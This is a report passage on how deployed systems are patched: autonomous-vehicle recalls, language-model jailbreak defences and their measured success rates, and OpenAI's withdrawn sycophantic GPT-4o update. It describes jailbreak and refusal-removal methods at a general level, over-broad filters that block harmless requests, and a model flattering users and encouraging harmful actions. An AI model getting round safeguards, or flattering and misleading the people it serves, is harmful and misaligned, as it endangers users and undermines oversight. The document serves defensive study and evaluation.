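The number of vehicles recalled has risen mostly because the fleet has grown. Each recall covers every car with the affected software or ability, whether or not that car ever showed the fault.

Waymo's filing lists 13 entries on three days in April and May, before the June update, and the November documents list 11 over about six weeks. Without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they met, nobody outside Waymo can say whether entries became rarer per closure. The update may well have prevented many, but it clearly did not make the cars reliable enough for people working behind the cones, and California judged the service by that standard.

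The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so when one misreads confusing cones, most others will get it right. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a layout, the next is likely to misread it too. Shared faults are easier to notice, because seven incidents in one day are hard to overlook, but they also mean a fleet can do a lot of damage before anyone has time to react.

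### What crash reports leave out

The crash rate can be low while the two faults recur, because neither fault caused a reported collision. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. Waymo's safety page also compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so even a serious freeway problem would not affect the 82 percent figure.

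Near misses of this kind come to light only if somebody is watching for them. Austin had put cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024, for reasons unrelated to driverless cars. A city without such cameras could have the same fault on its streets but record far fewer violations. The counts of 24 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta therefore reflect where people looked more than where Waymo's cars drove worst.

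Federal crash reporting also has large gaps, because the rules don't require companies to report driverless mileage and only Waymo volunteers it. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and 10 involving cars from Amazon's Zoox, but without mileage they could not calculate a crash rate for either company. For the same reason, the federal data would not show even a doubling or halving of Zoox's crash rate.

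The researchers also consider their method unsustainable, because a person has to read every crash description and the number of crashes grows with the fleets. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". A simple improvement would be to require every company to report its monthly mileage by city, road type and whether a driver was present.

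The system also depends on companies telling regulators what happened, and Cruise failed to do this properly after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The first impact would have been difficult for any driver to avoid. The dragging was a software fault, which Cruise fixed within weeks by updating 950 cars to stay where they were after such a crash. By then, the Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on 24 October, partly because it believed that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. The department said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

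Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play it in meetings with officials but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had also given NHTSA a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a month later, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again.

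Waymo had more faults, but California's restriction still let it operate on ordinary streets. This is partly because Waymo did less harm, as its incidents with buses and closed lanes injured nobody. Its openness probably helped too, since its filings gave dates, causes and failed attempts in enough detail to show that its repairs had fallen short. If a regulator can trust such an account, it can restrict one kind of driving and wait for a better repair; otherwise it has little choice but to stop the cars.

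This gives companies a good but imperfect reason to report honestly. California learned about the dragging because another agency knew of it. A company that hides a failure nobody else has seen does not face the same consequences.

### Old miles and new software

A more basic objection to all of these crash rates is that miles driven with old software are weaker evidence about new software. Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles with many versions of its software and more than one generation of sensors and computers. The cars that carry passengers next month may run a version that was not used for any of those miles.

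Waymo answers on its safety page that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. It adds that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often pool data on several manufacturers' systems in the same way. Most importantly, Waymo does not rely on past crash rates to approve new software. It tests each release against its own criteria and has a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to drive without a human driver.

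A running total is useful for judging the whole history of the service, but it is a poor way to spot a bad software release, even when many of the miles are recent. About 35 percent of the miles in the four cities date from the first half of 2026. If the injury crash rate had doubled on 1 January, the page would still have shown Waymo 74 percent below the human benchmark at the end of June, and most readers would have taken that as a sign that all was well.

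Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far, which is what the company wants to know. For someone deciding whether to get into the car tomorrow, the old miles are useful to the extent that new versions behave like old ones. The record gives some reason to think they do. Waymo's crash rate stayed about 82 percent below the benchmark from one period to the next, although the company kept changing the software. If new releases often made the cars much more dangerous in ordinary traffic, the rate would probably have changed more.

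Waymo could also check a new release faster than the objection suggests, at least for large changes. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the four cities and had roughly two injury crashes a week. If an update to the whole fleet doubled that rate, Waymo would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the increase after four weeks of driving. Detecting a 20 percent increase would take about 280 million miles, or a year and a half at that pace, and Waymo would have replaced the software long before then.

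Miles driven with earlier software are least useful for predicting rare behaviour. Waymo approved its August 2025 release after tens of millions of miles of good results, yet the release caused cars to drive past stopped school buses. Crash statistics did not reveal the fault before or after the release. The relevant evidence for such faults is how the current version behaves around buses, cones and police officers, and there are far fewer of these encounters than miles driven.

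Waymo could easily publish evidence of whether its repairs work, because it introduces updates gradually. For a while, some of its cars run the old software and others the new. During the school bus update, this lasted 12 days. If Waymo chose at random which cars got an update first and reported how both groups behaved at each stopped bus or closed lane, outsiders could see whether a repair worked without waiting for the next recall.

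## Patching language models against attackers

Patches for language models also have to work against people trying to get around them. Developers can now block a known jailbreak within weeks, and some have made new jailbreaks much harder to find. But a newer model is not reliably harder to break than the one it replaces, and government testers have eventually broken every system they have tried.

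### Retraining, filters and bans

A developer can patch a jailbreak by retraining the model, retraining a separate filter, or banning the accounts that use the jailbreak.

Developers can train a model further on examples of an attack paired with refusals. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed published defences in *SoK* and found that this approach is one of the most common. It adds very little computation to each answer because no extra program has to run. But the training takes a lot of computing, expertise and carefully chosen data, and developers have to repeat it for every model. It is also slow, and Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the safety training of released models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests or get worse at unrelated tasks.

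A filter is usually a smaller model, called a classifier, that checks the user's message, the main model's answer or both, and blocks anything it classes as harmful. The developer can retrain it much more often than the main model, and doing so leaves the main model unchanged. But the filter has to run on every request, which takes computing power and can delay the answer. Its main side effect is wrongful refusals, since many harmless requests, such as a nursing student's question about how a toxin acts, look like harmful ones.

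Banning an account takes effect immediately, but someone first has to find the abuse in the usage records, and a mistaken ban shuts out an innocent user. A ban also leaves the flaw in place, so other users can still exploit it, as can the banned person if they open another account. Developers may also know little about their users. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

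Bans are most useful together with a filter, because they limit how often an attacker can try. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. If attempts are independent, then:

chance of success before a ban = s / (s + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of attempts. Without bans, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed. If 5 percent of failed attempts lead to a ban, the chance of success falls to about 17 percent per account. An attacker with five accounts still has a 60 percent chance, so bans work much better if new accounts are hard to get.

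### A filter retrained in two weeks

The order to Anthropic followed a jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic retrained its filter over about two weeks, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

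Anthropic reports that the new filter blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also began inviting security researchers to submit new jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

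The 99 percent figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported and does not measure how often a modified version would get through. It is also unclear how much harm the patch prevented, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the patch was urgent because of the government's order rather than because the jailbreak was especially dangerous.

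Anthropic had already set the filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter reaches material in this margin rather than anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, which made the model less useful and harder to study. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

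The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology filter should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the filter on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diversions of biology requests to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Health and classroom questions now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

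Developers learn about wrongful refusals from use more easily than about successful jailbreaks, because a nurse who gets no answer may complain, while someone who gets a dangerous answer has good reason to keep quiet. User complaints alone would therefore push a developer towards looser filters. Anthropic says it verified that its new biology filter still generally stops harmful requests. To show that the new filter protects as well as the old one, it would need to compare how many harmful requests each misses, including requests from people trying to get round them.

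### How a patch changes the next attack

Unlike natural distribution shift, jailbreaks depend on the model's weaknesses. When a patch stops a jailbreak from working, people abandon it and look for one that works, so each patch influences which inputs the model receives next.

Suppose a chatbot faces 1,000 attacks a day. Of these, 800 use a popular jailbreak that always works, and 200 use another that works half the time, so 900 attacks succeed. The developer then blocks the popular jailbreak completely. If the developer tests the patch on the previous day's attacks, only 100 succeed, a fall of 89 percent. But if everyone who used the popular jailbreak switches to the other one, 500 attacks succeed, a fall of 44 percent. If somebody then finds a new jailbreak that works 90 percent of the time and everyone adopts it, 900 attacks succeed again.

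Testing a patch on old attacks is still useful for checking whether it does what the developer intended, but it can't show how many attacks will succeed a month later. The developer's records can also mislead if they rely on the filter to count attacks. The count misses attacks that get past the filter, so a month in which attackers found a way around it may look like a month with few attacks.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

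Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The detector labelled the latest messages as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers added them to its training data as if the labels were correct. With the detector set to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 percent to 0.3 percent. This worked as well as having people label every message.

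The method works because jailbreaks in the data changed gradually. A new one often resembled earlier ones enough for the detector to detect it, and training on it then helped the detector detect the next variation. If a jailbreak is unlike any before it, the detector may label it harmless, and retraining on that label will reinforce the mistake.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system that looks at what a message does instead of how it is worded. When the main model gives a harmful answer, the system checks whether the same jailbreak also gets the model to answer other forbidden requests. It recognised some new types of attack that the detector had missed, but produced more false alarms. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain a filter automatically.

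Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't write jailbreaks to evade it. Their results therefore show that a developer can keep up with jailbreaks as they spread and change, which is useful because many people copy jailbreaks rather than invent them. An attacker who tests messages against the detector until one gets through could succeed much more often than these figures suggest, and the weekly retraining might then teach the detector to accept that message.

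Part of the data is also simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 distinct texts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers used the votes to estimate how popular each text was on a given day, sampled accordingly, and paired each copy with a different harmful request. Real attacks probably varied more, which would make them harder to follow.

As with any detector, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare enough. Jailbreaks make up about a sixth of this dataset, but if they made up one in 10,000 requests, roughly ten out of eleven alarms would be false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

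### Newer versions are not always harder to break

If developers keep learning from attacks, later models should resist them better. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested this on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They used automated jailbreaks, small wording changes meant to make a model misclassify a text, and questions that made the model choose between a correct answer and a made-up one.

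They found no consistent improvement. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall, but the Llama 3 models did much worse than earlier ones. Larger models were not necessarily more robust. GPT-3.5 version 1106 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it but did worst on the other two tests. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from January 2024 and found that minor updates could make existing weaknesses worse. The GPT and Llama models they tested are now old, so these results are better evidence about what an update can do than about current models.

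Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) found more improvement in *Same Model, Different Weakness*. They tested 363 harmful requests, which experienced testers had written for an earlier study, on newer models from the same four developers. Each request had a text-only version and a version with an image. People rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

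The overall attack success rate fell from 62.4 to 41.2 percent for Mistral's Pixtral models, from 38.6 to 33.4 percent for Qwen and from 19.2 to 14.7 percent for GPT, and hardly changed for Claude. But the newer models' figures combine English and Spanish requests, while the older models received only English ones. In English alone, the rate fell by 12 points rather than 21 for Pixtral, and by about one point rather than 4.5 for GPT. The table gives the English results.

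| Older and newer model | Text only | Text with an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 30.1% → 17.7% | 8.4% → 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3% → 11.6% | 7.0% → 10.9% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 63.6% → 55.4% | 61.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 31.9% → 30.5% | 45.4% → 31.9% |

All four newer models resisted the text requests better, though Qwen only slightly. With images, GPT-5 was more than twice as vulnerable as GPT-4o, and Claude also got worse. Averaging the text and image results would hide these declines. Both generations received the same requests, so the results show how well the newer models resist old attacks, which is probably where patches help most.

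*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers three Anthropic models. An attacking language model tried to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests. Two types of attack ran against all three models, one that adapts to the model's replies and one that makes a single attempt without feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five other AI models rated the answer harmful.

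| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both types of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, adaptive attack | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, single-attempt attack | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Success rate of known fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

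Fable 5 was less vulnerable than the older Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the most vulnerable. Fable 5 did better partly because it often gave no answer, and an empty reply can't be harmful. When the models did answer, the adaptive attack worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. The single-attempt attack worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on the other two, and differences in how often the models answered don't explain that.

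The attacker also changed between rounds. Franco used one language model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a different one some months later to attack Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker could make Fable 5.1 look worse than it is but should not make it look safer, and Fable 5.1 was about half as vulnerable as Fable 5 to adaptive attacks on child safety (5.5 percent compared with 10.2 percent). Franco did not repeat the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

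The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judging models' five ratings must be "harmful" for an attack to count as successful. If one is enough, Opus 4.8 is slightly more vulnerable, with a success rate of 10.4 percent compared with 9.9 percent for Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1 is three times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the least vulnerable under every rule. The tests leave out some of the protections used in practice, such as output filters and monitoring, so the success rates in real use are probably lower.

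The clearest result is that adaptive attacks worked far more often than known fixed templates, which don't change in response to the model. The templates almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of the two models that faced them. Adaptive attacks on the same two models succeeded in 5 to 9 percent of attempts, with unanswered attempts included in the total. A developer who tested only with the templates would have concluded that both models were almost impossible to break.

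### From ten minutes to seven hours

Success rates depend heavily on the choice of requests and attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is more serious than a single bad answer because someone planning an attack would need help with many steps.

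The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system's protections against biological misuse, using a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the newer system's protections took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

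But the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The safeguards therefore protect almost entirely by making jailbreaks take time and skill to find.

The gains were also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of test attackers, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Even for the same kind of request, recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break.

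The seven-hour figure comes from one comparison of two systems that the institute does not name, so it can't show what any particular patch achieved. Expert hours are also an inconsistent measure, because the experts' skill can change. Davies said that whenever developers improved their defences, the institute's testers developed more sophisticated attacks. If the testers were more skilled by the time they attacked the newer system, the 40-fold figure understates the improvement.

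The latest figure is from May 2026, when the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The earlier seven-hour result was for biological misuse, so the shorter time doesn't mean that defences have weakened. If anything, it suggests that strong protection has spread beyond biology.

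In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Software may soon do most of the searching for jailbreaks, which would make the cost of running it a more useful measure of a system's defenses than the hours an expert spends.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to get past a model's safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area (chemical, biological or cyber attacks). Finding one cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than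 $14,000.

These are estimates for an unskilled attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools. For some of the models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. But every model faced the same attacks, so the gap between $58 and $14,000 is due much more to differences in the safeguards than to the testers' skill.

### What investment buys

Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks, yet Franco obtained hundreds of harmful answers from it. These results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for a single jailbreak that unlocks most requests in a few dangerous areas, whereas Franco counted individual harmful answers on topics ranging from insults to market manipulation. On cybersecurity requests, Franco's success rate was 0.28 percent against Fable 5 and 9.24 percent against Opus 4.8.

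Cybersecurity is also where Anthropic had worked hardest. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Fable 5.1 kept most of the gain in cybersecurity, with a rate of 1.17 percent, although its overall rate was the worst of the three. The large improvements the institute measured were also in an area where companies had put in work, biological misuse. They had added filters, given models more safety training and fixed the jailbreaks testers reported more quickly.

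Targeted investment therefore explains the findings better than general gains in capability do. When the institute compared models' capability with their robustness to attacks from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The results for Fable 5.1 and for GPT-5 with images also suggest that better protection in one area does not prevent losses elsewhere.

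It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from releasing the models. Davies said his team had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix a number of attacks, and those attacks came from invited experts rather than ordinary users. Public use probably helps more with blocking jailbreaks that are already spreading, as in the 2023 data. Nobody has measured the two effects separately, or shown whether fixes are gradually leaving fewer jailbreaks to find.

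Making a model harder to attack is worthwhile even if a determined expert always succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help from a model. 900 would give up within 10 minutes, another 90 within seven hours, and 10 would carry on longer. A model that takes 10 minutes to break would fail against 100 of them, and one that takes just over seven hours would fail against 10. The institute also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

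This benefit depends on successful attackers keeping their jailbreaks private. If one of the 10 posts a universal jailbreak online, the other 990 can use it within minutes, until the developer notices and blocks it. After publication, the speed of the patch matters more than the hours it took to find the jailbreak. A developer that watches the forums and can retrain a filter in days will limit the damage much more than one that waits for the next model.

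Developers also have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, since each patch takes work and may make the model refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score low on the first criterion, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. A shared scale might have given the government a reason to wait for a patch instead of restricting the models.

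### Models that nobody can patch

These repairs all require the developer to control the system. Some companies publish a model's weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. This makes the model cheaper to adapt and easier to study, but the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and the developer has no accounts to ban and no usage records that could reveal abuse. Users can also undo the safety training, which the institute reports can be done cheaply with basic techniques. The automated attackers in Franco's study were versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models modified to stop refusing harmful requests, because refusals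 would have spoiled the tests.

According to Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Such a comparison may understate the long-run difference, because a jailbreak for a closed model works only until the developer blocks it, while a method for removing an open model's refusals keeps working on every existing copy.

The best time for a developer to make an open-weight model safer is therefore before publishing it. The institute mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving useful ones intact, though it is unclear how precisely this works in practice. If it works, users couldn't simply switch the protection off. But a developer who discovers after publication that the data still contained dangerous material can correct only the next model.

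## Updates and user feedback that make a system worse

Developers can't fix or worsen a model that people have already downloaded, but a bad update can make a hosted chatbot worse for all its users within a day. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on what users had liked. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within a week.

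### The GPT-4o update

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

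Two changes that are harmless separately could make a system worse together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third. Starting from w = 0, a change that adds 0.2 leaves the honest reply ahead, so two such changes would each pass if tested separately. Together they raise w to 0.4, and training begins to reward flattery.

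In its first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account quantifies how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

The results of OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that research part of its release checks.

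It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. The test was unlikely to reveal the fault because its measures were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that relies on them.

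Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the testers explicitly reported it. OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few people's unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

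OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. According to the company, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Bloomberg reported that in one test, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder (cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*).

By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

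OpenAI also changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, would sometimes run an opt-in trial before a launch, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

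OpenAI noticed and reversed the failure quickly, but this is a weak example of a failure that only use could expose. Its testers had sensed a problem, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so it could have written a test for it beforehand. OpenAI did learn from use how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it says it had seen much less of a year earlier.

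### Do newer models flatter less?

OpenAI's newer models seem less likely to encourage delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and some through the API that software developers use. In the ordinary interface, GPT-5 scored about a third as high as GPT-4o for reinforcing delusions and a sixth as high for escalating them. But in open-ended intellectual conversations, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o. Two research assistants graded the conversations. GPT-5 did too, including its own, which may have biased the scores.

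Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also found that GPT-5.2 gave safer replies than GPT-4o in simulated psychosis, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). Among Google's models in *DelusionEval* (2026), the score for endorsing delusions fell from 59.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 47.7 to 61.9 between two versions of the smaller Flash-Lite model.

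Progress on everyday flattery is less evident. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user described a decision and leaned one way. Every model, on average, raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year, indistinguishable from no change. Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that Stanford University researchers found the tendency to agree with users had grown, even though nearly half of the known weaknesses they tracked had disappeared. Those weaknesses lasted an average of 16 months after someone first described them.

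Conlon and Schwardmann scored only each model's first reply. But in *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user push back over five messages, and 94 percent of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. Failure rates for the eight models they tested, all from 2026, ranged from 26.2 percent of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4 percent. Pulipaka and colleagues chose difficult scenarios, so the models probably fail less often in ordinary use. They did not test GPT-4o, so their results can't show how much sycophancy has changed since April 2025.

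Results from different tests are hard to combine because wording strongly affects them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made models change 46 percent of their answers, and another in which measured sycophancy depended on whether the user asked a question or made an assertion.

It is also unclear whether users' feedback generally pushes models towards flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, and that sycophancy made users trust the models more. Positive ratings could then reinforce sycophancy. But when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, their 1,500 participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Both results could be right if people like some flattery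 but not too much.

The same experiment suggests that extra flattery cancelled most of the effect of a chatbot's advice without making people more extreme. People chose between options in 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Compared with having no chat, talking to an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the effect was close to zero. Most of 249 experts had expected even the ordinary chatbot to drive people further apart. These tasks are weak evidence of how flattery affects someone in a mental-health crisis.

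### When a model influences its own training data

Ratings of one version of a chatbot help train the next, so a model can influence the data that developers later use to judge and improve it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A sepsis alert can have the opposite effect, because it can prompt treatment that makes sepsis less likely, and developers may then retrain the alert on data from those patients.

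Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that arise while that model is in use, and Risk(θ, D) for its average error on data D. Retraining repeats this step:

next θ = the θ′ that minimises Risk(θ′, D(current θ))

A model is stable if this step returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is a model's error on the data that deploying it would produce.

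Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits a video site. Suppose the site predicts the chance that a certain group will watch a video, and displays the video more prominently when that chance is high. If the site predicts 50 percent, 70 percent watch. Each further point in the prediction adds 0.2 points:

percent who watch = 70 + 0.2 × (predicted percent − 50)

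1. The site predicts 50 percent, and 70 percent watch.
2. It retrains and predicts 70 percent. The video becomes more prominent, and 74 percent watch.
3. It predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent watch.
4. After a few more rounds it predicts 75 percent, and 75 percent watch.

The last model is stable. Its predictions match what happens, so monitoring would detect no problem and retraining would change nothing. But the model is not optimal, because predicting about 83 percent would lower the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Only about 77 percent would then watch, but viewers' behaviour would be more uniform and so easier to predict.

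In a later review, also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this second way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning". They compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. Even "optimal" means only the lowest error, so neither 75 nor 83 percent measures whether people were glad they watched the video.

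Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. In the video example, each round closes four fifths of the remaining gap between the prediction and 75 percent. If raising the prediction by one point raised the outcome by more than one point, each round would move the prediction further from the point where it matches the outcome.

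The theory also shows how a fault in a chatbot could persist. Suppose people who dislike flattery stop using the chatbot. The remaining users' ratings then favour flattery more strongly, and each new model trained on them looks like a success. OpenAI's accounts describe one bad update rather than a long cycle like this. To detect such a cycle, a developer would need information from outside it, such as expert reviews or interviews with people who have left.

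### Better on average, worse in some cases

An update can raise a model's average score and still break things that used to work. Average accuracy shows only the difference between the two effects:

change in accuracy = (failures fixed − successes broken) / number of cases

Suppose two updates each raise a system's score from 800 to 830 correct answers out of 1,000. One fixes 35 answers and breaks 5, while the other fixes 130 and breaks 100. Despite the equal scores, the second update will cause far more trouble for people who relied on the old answers.

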